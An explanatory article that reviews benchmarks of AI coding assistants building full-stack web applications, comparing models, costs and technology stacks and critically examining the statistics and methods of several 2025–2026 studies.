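| Model | Score (v1.1) | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | $22.13 | 41 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.9% | $8.11 | 37 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | $38.51 | 39 min |
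| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1017) | 87.7% | $0.58 | 16 min |
| Muse Ember | 83.7% | $0.05 | 3 min |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | $40.27 | 224 min |

Muse Ember cost about 1/440 as much as Fable 5.2 and scored ten points lower. 16% of its workflows failed, compared with 6% for Fable 5.2. Whether the saving is worth the extra failures depends on who will find and fix the faults.

The November ranking includes a few models in harnesses other than OpenHands. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9% in OpenHands at $16.66 per application, and 58.2% in OpenAI's Codex at $3.63. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better in Claude Code than in OpenHands (55.8% against 51.5%), though that gap could be due to chance. Someone using one of these products may therefore get a less complete application than they would expect from the model's main score, and pay less for it.

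Spending more on the same model has mixed results. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built the 50 applications at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Each model worked either alone or as a team, with a lead agent that could delegate to up to five others at once. Working alone, Sol rose from 77.6% at medium effort to 89.0% at maximum, for about four times the cost. Opus scored 91.5% at medium effort and 89.8% at maximum, which isn't a significant difference, for almost six times the cost.

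Working in a team raised Sol's score at medium effort by 7.3 points, the only significant gain in four comparisons. An Opus team at maximum effort cost $122 per application, took nearly three hours and scored 3.4 points more than Opus alone, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +8.3. Vals AI ran each setup once, under the old rules. At scores around 90%, some of the remaining failures may have been grading mistakes, which extra work by the builder would not fix.

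### From 61.8% to 83.5%

Tran and colleagues' March 2026 paper covers 16 models, and the best, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%. That is the figure to cite, because it appears in the latest version of the paper. Some descriptions of the paper give 58% instead, and its conference page has both, with 58% in the one-line summary and 61.8% in the abstract. The 58% seems to come from another version, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

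The rise from 61.8% to 83.5% understates the progress, because the later model was graded by a stricter standard. On version 1.1, where both models have scores, the best result rose from 61.8% to 93.8% in about eight months, so the share of failed workflows fell from 38% to 6%. Google's models show the same trend over a year. Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 14.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored 32.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon had reached 91.9% by November 2026.

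It's harder to know how far this progress extends beyond the benchmark. The test specifications are secret, but the paper includes the full system prompt, which requires React and Supabase, so developers could have trained their models on many similar applications without seeing the test set.

### Where the failures were

Tran and colleagues examined the failures of the March models. Few applications were about 60% complete, although the average was 61.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex's applications most often passed either less than an eighth of the workflows or more than seven eighths.

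The top five models built 250 applications, of which 22 (8.8%) were perfect and 32 (12.8%) scored zero. Of the applications built by the bottom five models, 73.2% scored zero. Tran and colleagues conclude that models improved mainly by producing fewer complete failures, and much less by adding a few more working features to every application.

All 32 of the top models' zero-scoring applications started, but a broken sign-up form or a faulty database connection can still make every workflow fail. The React code that runs in Ana's browser needs the address of Supabase, which Vite writes into the code at build time. If the model supplies the address only when the container starts, Ana sees a normal login page, but nothing happens when she submits her details. Tran and colleagues list this among the most common problems they found when inspecting the models' work. The best models solved it, while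 weaker ones spent many turns on it or never solved it.

The team sorted the failed workflows of all 16 models into six categories, looking only at applications that started. The examples show what each category might look like in the booking system.

| What went wrong | Share of failed workflows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% | There is no way to cancel a booking |
| Sign-up, login or role | 20.4% | Ana can't create an account |
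| Permitted action blocked | 14.8% | The database rejects a valid booking |
| Display or navigation | 6.0% | The calendar page stays blank |
| Wrong data or server logic | 1.9% | The booking is saved for the wrong room |
| Other | 10.2% | |

The most common cause of a blocked action was a mistake in Supabase's row-level security, the database rules that set which rows each user may read or change. If the model turns on row-level security but writes no rule that lets staff add a row to `bookings`, Ana can log in and fill in the form, but the database rejects the new row.

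These percentages count workflows rather than faults, which probably inflates the login category, because one broken sign-up form can make ten workflows fail where a missing "Cancel" button may affect only one. The 1.9% for wrong data is probably too low, because the browser agent has no access to the database and a faulty conflict check could be counted as a missing feature.

Weaker models also accounted for more of the failures, so the table reflects their faults more than those of the leading models. The pattern varied even among the 16. Missing features made up 58.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, and login and role faults made up 30.3% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. Tran and colleagues have not published a similar breakdown for the current leading models, though they note that Fable 5.2 still had a few low-scoring applications in November.

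### Harder applications and outside services

Scores also depended heavily on the kind of application.

| Applications | Number | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside service | 37 | 71.3% | 63.6% | 34.2% |
| Email only | 4 | 55.0% | 46.3% | 23.2% |
| Payments only | 2 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Email and payments | 7 | 29.6% | 41.6% | 13.5% |
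| Personal use | 12 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Solo founder | 21 | 60.7% | 61.8% | 30.2% |
| Company tools | 17 | 52.4% | 53.0% | 19.0% |

Payments require several steps to work together. The application sends the customer to a payment page run by Stripe, and Stripe sends the customer back. The application's server must then check with Stripe that the payment went through before marking the order as paid. The model therefore has to build and connect a small Express.js server, which most of the other applications don't need.

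Still, the table doesn't show how much of the drop is due to payments. Applications that take payments may also have more user roles and more pages, and only nine of the 50 take them. A fairer test would use pairs of specifications that differ only in whether they include payments.

Tran and colleagues also divide the applications into 23 easy, 19 medium and 8 hard ones, according to how well the 16 models did on them. The average score therefore falls by definition, from 44.3% to 21.4% to 6.0%. The drop is more informative for the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 81.9% on the easy applications and 13.1% on the hard ones, so it mostly struggled where weaker models did.

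### Models that tested their own work

Across the 16 models, those that used the browser more often while building tended to score higher (r = 0.72 between browser actions per application and score). The correlation was the same after Tran and colleagues controlled for how long each model took, so it doesn't simply reflect longer runs. The number of code edits had almost no relation to the score (r = 0.09).

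With only 16 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.90. This range is probably too narrow, because several of the models are closely related, including two settings of Claude Opus 4.6.

The correlation could also exist even if testing has no effect. A more capable model may write better code and follow the testing instruction more closely. Or a good build could lead to more browsing, since opening the browser is of little use until the application starts. Finally, Tran and colleagues had turned off image input for GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so these models couldn't look at screenshots of their own pages. All three scored below 25%, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

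A better test would have one model build the same applications several times with the browser and several times without it. Lu and colleagues did something similar for servers. When they removed their system's tool for testing its own API, more of its builds passed tests without using the database properly. Self-testing therefore seems likely to help, though nobody has measured how much of the 0.72 it explains.

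More testing may help less once a model is good. In the experiment with teams, Opus's lead agent usually sent out builders and testers in successive waves, and neither Opus team scored significantly higher than Opus alone. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing either, because the teams differed from the single agent in other ways.

### Whole products instead of one-page specifications

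In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) gave models 12 tasks that involved building working copies of commercial web products, including the appointment calendar Calendly, the online shop system Shopify and the note-taking tool Notion. A specification in Vibe Code Bench fits on a page, whereas these describe the API in detail, along with how the product must start and store its data. They leave the choice of technology to the model. Each also includes one deliberately difficult requirement that is central to the product. For Calendly, this is offering the right free times across time zones without double booking.

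Scripts run 39 to 187 tests per task by sending requests to the application's API, and an AI agent tests the interface in a browser. Each part counts for half the score. To show that the tests are fair, experts wrote a reference solution for every task, and each solution had to score 100% in three separate gradings. Eight models then each built every product three times, for 288 builds in total.

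All eight also appear in the November ranking of Vibe Code Bench.

| Model | Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | SWE-Marathon-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 69.0% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.7% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.0% | 27% |

The two rankings agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with eight models. GPT-5.6 Luna is the clearest example of the mismatch. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the one-page specifications in Vibe Code Bench but far worse on the large products in SWE-Marathon-Ext, so a buyer couldn't have predicted the second result from the first. Task size may not be the only reason for the difference, since SWE-Marathon-Ext also uses a different harness, Terminus, and tests the API directly.

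The API and browser halves of the score often differed for the same product. GPT-5.5's copies of the customer database HubSpot passed about 85% of the API tests but only about 14% of the browser checks, because users couldn't reach many of the functions through the interface. In GPT-5.6 Sol's applications, some tasks appeared to succeed on screen, but the server had saved the wrong change or none at all.

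### Double bookings in two thirds of the calendars

In 16 of 24 Calendly copies, two people who requested the same time at the same moment could both book it, which a booking system is meant to prevent. In 22 of 24 Shopify copies, two customers could both buy the last item in stock. The usual protection is a lock or a database transaction, which makes the second request wait until the first has finished. These builds lacked a working one. Vibe Code Bench's browser agent could easily miss these faults because it takes one step at a time.

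Handling time was another common problem. In 18 of 24 Calendly builds, people could book an appointment during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. The code used local clock times and never used a time-zone database. Across all the products, 57% of the tests involving time failed, compared with 50% of those on simultaneous or repeated requests.

The generated applications also accepted requests they should have rejected. Of 24 Notion copies, 23 accepted badly formed dates or invalid choices, and 18 of 24 copies of the design tool Figma let users open other people's private workspaces. Tests of refusals and error codes failed 37% of the time, less often than other tests, but the problem affected nearly every product.

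Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models build the standard parts reliably but fail at the difficult requirement that makes each product useful. Calendly builds passed 84% of the tests on basic features but only 33% of those on scheduling. However, the chart behind this conclusion compares the group of tests that models handled best with the group they handled worst, so it would show a gap even if the difficult requirement were no harder than the rest. HubSpot and Zapier both have 0% for their difficult requirement, but the same article also gives both 0% on tests of the user interface, so interface failures may explain the zeros. The counts of double bookings and oversold stock are better evidence because they describe specific faults.

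### Adding features over time

The models in SWE-Marathon-Ext date from August 2026 or earlier, and newer models do better on at least one test of large products. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had nine models build 17 web products through a total of 241 feature requests and tested each product only when it was finished. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. None of the models with downloadable weights delivered a fully working product.

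The 544 test plans come to 32 per product. If each plan passed independently with probability 0.98, all 32 would pass 52% of the time (0.98³²). The best result was higher, at 65%, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain builds. Even if each test plan had a 98% chance of passing, there would still be a substantial chance that something doesn't work for the office using the booking system.

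Catasta also found that the share of fully working products on the public tasks rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Replit uses this benchmark to choose the models for its app builder.

Results are lower when each addition is a large engineering job. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps, where each step would take hours and starts from the code the model already wrote. The best model solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 were not solved by any model. On a ten-step chain, a success rate of about 84% per step would produce that 18.5%, so a model can be fairly reliable at each step and still rarely complete the chain. The tasks aren't limited to web applications, but a booking system that gains recurring meetings one month and a second office the next would face the same problem, because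 every addition depends on the tables and code from the first build.

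## The same application in six technology stacks: the 2025 study

Most of the scores so far come from tests that either prescribed one technology stack or let the model choose, so they don't show how the same booking system would turn out in a less popular stack. Gu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by keeping the requirements the same and changing the stack. They presented the study at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference.

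The "Matthew effect" in the study's title is the tendency of those who already have an advantage to gain more. The researchers suspect a loop in which models write better code in popular tools because their training data contain more code that uses them, developers who rely on coding assistants then choose those tools, and the code they publish trains the next models. The experiments test only the first step, by measuring how success varies with popularity at one point in time. They don't follow developers' choices or compare successive models, so they can't show whether the gap between popular and niche tools is growing.

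### Seventeen applications, six stacks

The 17 applications are everyday ones, such as a web shop, a library system, cinema ticket booking, a parking payment record, a birthday reminder and the meeting-room booking system. With six stacks, that makes 102 combinations.

| Interface | Server | ORM | Result in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vue | Spring Boot (Java) | Hibernate | Most tasks solved, often in 1 to 3 attempts |
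| React | Express.js (JavaScript) | Prisma | Same |
| Left open | Django (Python) | Django ORM | Same |
| Preact | Gin (Go) | GORM | None given separately |
| Svelte | FastAPI (Python) | SQLAlchemy | Many tasks took over 5 attempts or never worked |
| SolidJS | Actix Web (Rust) | SeaORM | Same |

Gu and colleagues used Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude 4 Sonnet, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5. The written results don't separate the three assistants, so they don't show whether one model did better with the Rust stack than the other.

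The study shows its results in a heatmap of tasks and stacks, where darker areas mark repeated failures. The text describes these results with words such as "majority" and "many" and gives no count for any stack. The study reports the same pattern for small tools, such as the birthday reminder, and for larger management systems.

The reported gap is large, but 17 tasks are too few to rank stacks that are close together. A success rate based on 17 tasks has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/17)). The article also doesn't mention repeated builds. Repeated builds in Vibe Code Bench showed that the same model can produce a much better or worse application on a second try, so a single dark square in the heatmap is weak evidence about that task.

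The result for Svelte and FastAPI doesn't fit a ranking by popularity. Both have more than 84,000 stars on GitHub, far more than Preact's 38,000, and Gu and colleagues rate demand for this stack in job advertisements as medium to high. Its code is in Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used languages, so the difficulty didn't come from a shortage of public code in those languages.

### Passing error messages back

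Each run began with a prompt containing the requirements and the stack. After that, the experimenter only copied unedited error messages into the chat, without writing code or giving advice. For example, if the Rust compiler rejected the booking system because one function returned a date as text and another expected a time, the experimenter would paste in the compiler's message, the assistant would change the code, and the experimenter would try again. The run ended when the application worked or the number of attempts reached a fixed limit.

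This procedure gives every stack the same kind of help. Otherwise, an experimenter who knew React well and Rust badly might get the React builds working with a good hint. The procedure also resembles what people who can't program do when they paste in whatever appears on the screen.

It works less well for faults that produce no message, such as a missing conflict check. Gu and colleagues include "functional shortcomings" among the errors that the experimenter passed on, so the experimenter must have noticed and described them. The wording could matter a lot, since GLM-5 got much further with detailed failure messages in the test by Sobal and colleagues.

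The experimenter also decided when an application worked, using the rule that "all core functional requirements were satisfactorily met". The article describes no test script, list of checks or second tester. The experimenter knew which stack each application used, and could have unintentionally been quicker to accept a React build than a Rust one.

It is also unclear which requirements counted as core. The full booking prompt requires login, editing and deletion of bookings, and conflict detection, but a separate table headed "Core Functional Requirements" lists only displaying rooms, reserving and checking availability in time slots, and viewing bookings. An experimenter who worked from the table could have accepted a system that allows double bookings.

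The article has screenshots of one running application per stack, including the booking system in React and Express.js and a program for managing parcel pickup codes in SolidJS and Actix Web. At least one application in the Rust stack therefore ran, though a screenshot can't show whether the server saved anything.

### How to count the runs that never worked

The number of attempts until an application works is a useful measure because, unlike a pass or fail result, it separates a build that needed one correction from one that needed eight. However, if an evaluator builds five applications in each of two stacks and stops each build after ten attempts, any application that still doesn't work has no such number.

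| Stack | Attempts until each application worked |
|---|---|
| Mainstream | 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 |
| Niche | 2, 3, 4, never, never |

The average over successful runs alone is 3.2 attempts for the mainstream stack and 3.0 for the niche stack, so the niche stack looks slightly better even though two of its five applications never worked. Counting each failure as 10 attempts, the limit, raises the niche stack's average to 5.8. If the limit were 20 and the two applications still didn't work, the average would be 9.8, so this figure depends on the limit the evaluator chooses as well as on the assistant.

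Statisticians call such runs censored, because the evaluator knows only that the true number is above ten. A better summary is the share of applications that work within a given number of attempts. Within three attempts, 80% worked in the mainstream stack and 40% in the niche one. Within ten, the shares were 100% and 60%. Calculating these shares doesn't require guessing what would have happened after the tenth attempt. The median also works if more than half of the runs succeed. Here it is 2 attempts for the mainstream stack and 4 for the niche one.

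If the evaluator gives up earlier on some runs than on others, the simple share no longer works. The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share of applications that still don't work after k attempts:

S(k) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of runs that reached attempt i, and dᵢ is the number that succeeded on it. A run that the evaluator abandons after six attempts counts only in n₁ to n₆. The estimate assumes that abandoned runs were as likely to succeed as the others, which is doubtful if the evaluator abandons the ones that look hopeless.

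Gu and colleagues say that they set the limit in advance, but they don't say what it was, so a task that "could not be completed" may have failed six times or thirty. A reader who had the limit and the number of attempts for every run could calculate all of the figures above.

An attempt also means something slightly different in each stack. A misspelt field name always requires an attempt in Rust, but in Express.js only if the experimenter opens the page that depends on it. Some of the extra attempts in the Rust stack may therefore have dealt with faults that the experimenter never found in the JavaScript builds. But a compiler can list many errors at once, and the assistant can fix them all in a single attempt.

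### Whether the six prompts were equivalent

The six versions of the booking prompt share the same tables and requirements, but the Django version asks for "a modern JavaScript framework (specify which one)" for the interface, while the other five name theirs. The assistant could therefore choose React, or whichever framework it handled best, and could choose a different one for each of the 17 tasks. Django's good result is evidence about Django on the server combined with an interface framework of the assistant's choice. Naming Svelte in the Django prompt would have made the comparison with the FastAPI stack fairer.

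The prompts also differ in smaller ways. The Vue and React prompts specify proper error handling, unlike the Go and Rust prompts. The Go prompt specifies an API with "minimal overhead" and the Rust prompt a "focus on performance", which might lead the assistant to write more elaborate code. These phrases probably matter less than the open interface.

Gu and colleagues state that the prompts for the other 16 applications had the same format, but the example they print for cinema tickets is a short paragraph without a table structure. It also specifies SQLite, whereas the booking prompt specifies PostgreSQL. SQLite keeps its data in a file and needs no separate server, which removes a common source of setup errors. If only some tasks or stacks used SQLite, that could account for part of the difference in their results.

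### Eight tasks with three stacks each

In another set of experiments, the assistants received eight more specialized tasks, each with three possible stacks. The table lists the main tools in the order they appear in the prompts.

| Task | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| API gateway | Rust, Axum | Go, Gin | Python, FastAPI |
| Chat server | Elixir, Phoenix | Node.js, Socket.IO | Go, Gorilla |
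| Data analysis | Python, Pandas | Java, Spark | Julia, Genie |
| Task queue | Python, Celery | Go, Asynq | Rust, Tokio |
| Blog API | Node.js, Apollo | Python, Strawberry | Rust, async-graphql |
| Event streaming | Java, Kafka | Go, NATS | Python, RabbitMQ |
| Image classifier | Python, PyTorch Mobile | Go, TensorFlow Lite | Rust, tract |
| Blockchain explorer | React, Express.js | Python, Django | Rust, Actix Web |

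Gu and colleagues report that the mainstream stacks (their group A) typically needed one or two rounds of correction, the middle group (B) needed two or three, and the niche group (C) often needed five to ten.

In three of the eight tasks, however, the letters don't run from mainstream to niche. For the API gateway, option A is Rust and option C is Python, the reverse of the intended order. For the chat server, option A is Elixir, which the study classes as niche. For event streaming, option C is Python with FastAPI. If the results used these letters, Rust would have been easy and Python hard for the gateway, which would contradict the conclusion. More likely, the team sorted the stacks by popularity before drawing the chart, but the article doesn't mention this, and a reader can't check which stack went into which group.

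The examples in the results don't match the prompts either. They include API gateways, distributed key-value stores and chatbots, but only the gateway is among the eight tasks. The study's description lists Haskell, Clojure and F# as alternatives for functional programming, but none of them appears in the eight prompts. Clojure and F# do appear in a figure that shows task-management applications, with no count of attempts. The reported five to ten rounds are therefore not evidence about these three languages unless the team ran experiments it doesn't describe.

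These tasks also provide less evidence about full-stack applications, because only the blockchain explorer must have a web interface. The run could end once the system was "runnable", a lower standard than working as specified. The article also describes the corrections as "guidance", although the experimenter was not supposed to give any in the 17 main tasks.

Gu and colleagues also conclude that the models "disproportionately favored" solutions in Python and JavaScript, even where Go or Rust would suit the task better. But every prompt required the assistant to use exactly the given stack. A test of preference would leave the stack open and count which stacks the assistant chose.

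### Programming puzzles in eight languages

The 2025 study also includes a much larger test of programming languages, with exact counts. It uses 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each problem asks for a short piece of code, such as a function that finds the missing number in a sequence, which the website checks with hidden tests. Five models answered every problem in eight languages, giving 120,440 answers. The table shows the share of problems each model solved with its first answer.

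| Language | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8% | 67.9% | 62.9% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Java | 79.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 32.6% |
| C++ | 78.8% | 68.7% | 64.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| Go | 76.8% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| JavaScript | 75.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 45.6% | 38.6% |
| Rust | 71.2% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
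| Erlang | 24.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Racket | 20.8% | 17.1% | 11.1% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Every model did far worse in Erlang and Racket than in Python. DeepSeek-V3's scores drop sharply for the niche languages but don't decline steadily before that. The first six languages are within nine points of one another, and Go is slightly ahead of the more popular JavaScript. None of the six stacks uses Erlang or Racket, so the largest gaps in the language test are in languages the applications didn't need.

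The Rust results depend heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.2% of the problems in Rust and Qwen3-Turbo solved 2.2%, a gap of 69 points, compared with 43 points in Python. At least for Rust, this makes it hard to accept the claim by Gu and colleagues that popularity predicts success better than the model's ability does. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, which built the applications, weren't included in the language test, so the study doesn't show how well they write Rust on its own.

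The test also left out most of what makes a coding assistant useful. The models had no compiler, documentation or second attempt, and the prompt told them not to reason step by step. One wrong type in a Rust function counted as a complete failure, although an assistant that could read the compiler's error message might have fixed it at once.

Gu and colleagues write that the gap in success rates between popular and niche languages reaches 95 percentage points on hard problems. That can't be right, because in the same passage they report success rates of 50% to 63% in popular languages and 0% to 6% in less popular ones, a gap of at most 63 points. They may have meant a relative drop. DeepSeek-V3 solved 426 of the 720 hard problems in Python and 33 in Erlang, which is 92% fewer but a gap of 54.6 points.

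For DeepSeek-V3, the gap between Python and Erlang calculated from the counts is 39.9 points on easy problems, 63.8 on medium ones and 54.6 on hard ones. This also contradicts the statement that the gap keeps widening as problems get harder. The gap narrows on hard problems because Erlang's score is already close to zero, while Python's can still drop.

The article also compares the average pass rate for Python, C++, Java and JavaScript with the average for the other four languages. It reports a difference of 49.6 points for DeepSeek-V3, but the pass rates in the table above give 30.1. The published differences for the other four models are also 9 to 11 points too high. These discrepancies don't affect the basic finding about Erlang and Racket, which is clear from the raw counts.

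### What the compile errors mean

Gu and colleagues use the types of failure to explain the gap. They write that most failed programs in popular languages run but crash or give a wrong answer, while most failed programs in niche languages don't compile. They infer that the models had too little training data to learn even the basic rules of the niche languages. The types of failure are their main evidence for this cause, because a low score alone could have many explanations.

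The counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash show a difficulty with this argument.

| Language | Compile errors | Runtime errors | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0 | 726 | 217 |
| JavaScript | 0 | 781 | 275 |
| C++ | 744 | 13 | 164 |
| Java | 739 | 39 | 157 |
| Go | 1,377 | 7 | 105 |
| Rust | 1,311 | 17 | 115 |
| Racket | 2,184 | 200 | 94 |
| Erlang | 2,824 | 145 | 4 |

About a quarter of the answers in C++ and in Java didn't compile. Both are among the most popular languages, and a model that solves more than two thirds of the problems in C++ can evidently follow the language's basic rules. Python and JavaScript have no compile errors here because LeetCode reports their faults when the program runs. They have almost as many runtime errors as C++ and Java have compile errors, so the same problem may have affected about a quarter of the answers in all four languages.

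DeepSeek-V3 shows the same pattern once an apparent mistake is corrected. Its rows list 162 compile errors and no wrong answers in Python, where every other model has no compile errors, so the two columns are probably swapped. Switching them back gives 450 compile errors in C++ and 412 in Java, and 418 runtime errors in Python and 469 in JavaScript.

One possible cause is the code that extracted each program from the model's reply. It removed explanations, comments and test code, and a mistake there could have damaged a correct answer. The published rule for finding the start of a code block accepts only letters and digits in the language label, so it would miss a block labelled "c++". But this labelling problem can't be the main cause, since the label "java" fits the rule and Java had almost as many failures.

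The prompt is a more likely culprit. Its template contains the title and description of each problem but not the starter code, the few lines that fix the name and inputs of the function. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LeetCodeDataset*, collected the description and the starter code as separate items. In one of their examples, the description asks for the value removed from an evenly spaced list, and the starter code is

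```
class Solution:
    def missingNumber(self, arr: List[int]) -> int:
```

The description doesn't include the name `missingNumber`. A model that calls its function `findRemoved` may solve the problem correctly and still fail, because LeetCode's tests call `missingNumber`. This would cause a compile error in C++ or Java and a runtime error in Python or JavaScript, and the counts seem to fit that pattern. Rerunning the same problems with the starter code would show how many failures disappear.

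*Perish or Flourish?* (2026), which tested models on LeetCode problems in the functional languages Haskell and OCaml, supports this explanation. LeetCode has no starter code for either language, and models struggled to work out the inputs and types without it, so the researchers wrote a program to generate it before the test.

Missing starter code could also have widened the gap between languages. Models can reproduce the required names from solutions people have posted online, and many more of those are in Python than in Erlang. Part of the low Erlang score might therefore come from models getting LeetCode's Erlang conventions wrong, which would hardly matter for building a booking system.

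*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) found far fewer basic errors in niche languages. Syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures, except in languages with almost no public code, where they were common. GPT-4o solved 60% of the short HumanEval problems in Racket. In the LeetCode test, compile errors made up 87.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures in Racket. Syntax errors and compile errors aren't the same measure, since a program with perfect syntax can fail to compile because of a wrong name or type. For the same reason, compile errors are poor evidence that a model doesn't know a language's syntax.

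The most common compile errors can be trivial. In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), missing imports caused 56.6% of the compile errors in C++ and 20.5% of those in Rust. An import is a line that makes a library available to the program, and an assistant given the compiler's message can often fix the error by adding that line.

Even so, the language gap is probably real. Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly twice as many compile errors in Rust as in C++, and nearly four times as many in Erlang, though the missing starter code may account for some of that too. The counts support the claim that models wrote fewer acceptable answers in niche languages, but they are much weaker evidence of why.

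### Old problems and old models

Most of the 3,011 LeetCode problems in the test must have been public for years, along with their solutions, although Gu and colleagues write that they chose problems newly released in 2025 so that models couldn't recall the answers. Xia and colleagues counted about 3,505 problems on the website at the end of March 2025, with roughly 350 new ones a year.

Remembered solutions probably raised the scores in popular languages. Xia and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 in Python on 256 problems released after July 2024, and it solved 35.6% of them, compared with 79.8% in the test by Gu and colleagues. On medium problems, the scores were 31.9% and 84.8%. The two teams may have used different releases of the model, and the newer problems may be harder, but the gap is so large that recall likely explains much of it. An office's booking system has its own rules and tables,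 so an assistant building one would benefit less from remembered solutions.

The models are now out of date. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 are from 2025, and the models in the language test are older or smaller. The Vibe Code Bench results showed that newer models build far more complete applications, at least in React and Supabase. There seems to be no published repeat of the six-stack experiment with models from 2026. The reported one to three attempts in React and more than five in Rust are therefore unlikely to match what a developer would see today.

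## Why results differ between stacks, and how to measure the difference

The Rust stack in the 2025 study has less public code than the React one, but it also has a stricter compiler, younger tools, and fewer tutorials and project templates. Any of these differences could explain why assistants needed more attempts with it. The cause matters because a framework's makers can improve a template fairly quickly but can't produce ten years of public code.

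### Less public code to learn from

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) report in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* that The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, holds around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust, and even less of OCaml, a functional language. They asked five recent models to solve the same 100 programming-contest problems in these four languages. The programs only read and print text, so the same tests work in every language. The models had up to 40 turns, and could use the compiler and run all the tests.

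Four of the five models were about as accurate in OCaml as in Python, while Gemma did much worse. The main difference was in how many output tokens the models used. On the same problem, they used between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many in OCaml as in Python. For Rust, the results ranged from no clear difference for Gemma to 1.57 times as many for GLM-5.2. The models repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile in the less familiar languages, and some solved the problem in Python first. Qwen3.6 typically needed six turns to write a correct program in OCaml, compared with one in Python.

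When feedback is good, a shortage of public code seems to cause extra work more often than failure. This may partly explain why the LeetCode test, which allowed one answer and no compiler, found such large gaps. But contest problems don't involve frameworks, so the result doesn't show whether a model can connect Actix Web to SeaORM.

A more direct test is to add training data and measure whether performance changes. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* describes MultiPL-T, a method that generates artificial training examples for little-used languages. Training on these examples improved models' performance in five such languages. More training data can therefore help, but this doesn't show how much of the gap between two web stacks it would close.

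*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It tested models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages, and Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems but only 40.3% of the Python ones. This is probably because the team dropped every problem that a weaker model solved ten times out of ten, which removed about a quarter of the Python problems. The weaker model was poor at little-used languages, so it failed easy problems there too, and these stayed in the test.

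The published counts support this explanation. Chou and colleagues made a shorter version of the benchmark from the harder problems that at least two models had solved. Their figures imply that they removed up to 132 of the 198 Elixir problems because too many models had solved them, compared with up to 59 of the 196 Python problems. In the shorter version, Opus 4's lead in Elixir shrank from 40 points to 9. The high Elixir scores are therefore poor evidence that models write better Elixir than Python.

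### Back ends in eight languages

Results from real server projects are closer to those from the booking system. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has 224 tasks from open-source projects in eight languages and 19 frameworks. For each task, the evaluators remove the code behind part of an API, and the model has to restore it. In 92 tasks, the model must also set up the environment so that the server starts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with three attempts per task. The task counts are inferred from the percentages and add up to 224.

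| Language | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 10 | 73.3% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Go | 29 | 75.9% | 56.9% | 64.4% |
| JavaScript | 38 | 69.3% | 46.5% | 57.0% |
| Java | 34 | 67.6% | 67.6% | 57.8% |
| PHP | 33 | 74.7% | 44.4% | 48.5% |
| Ruby | 33 | 51.5% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| C# | 43 | 46.5% | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Rust | 4 | 33.3% | 41.7% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues call Rust an extreme case because most models solved none of its four tasks. But with so few tasks, a model that could solve half of all such tasks would still fail all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), if its three attempts at a task always had the same result. GPT-5 did better in Rust than in Python, which has only ten tasks.

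C# has the most tasks and the second-lowest score for each of the three models, although it is a popular language. Each language has its own projects here, so the C# tasks may be harder. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 86.7% of attempts at analytics tasks but 47.8% at developer tools, so a language with many developer-tool tasks would score lower for that reason alone.

### Rival libraries within one language

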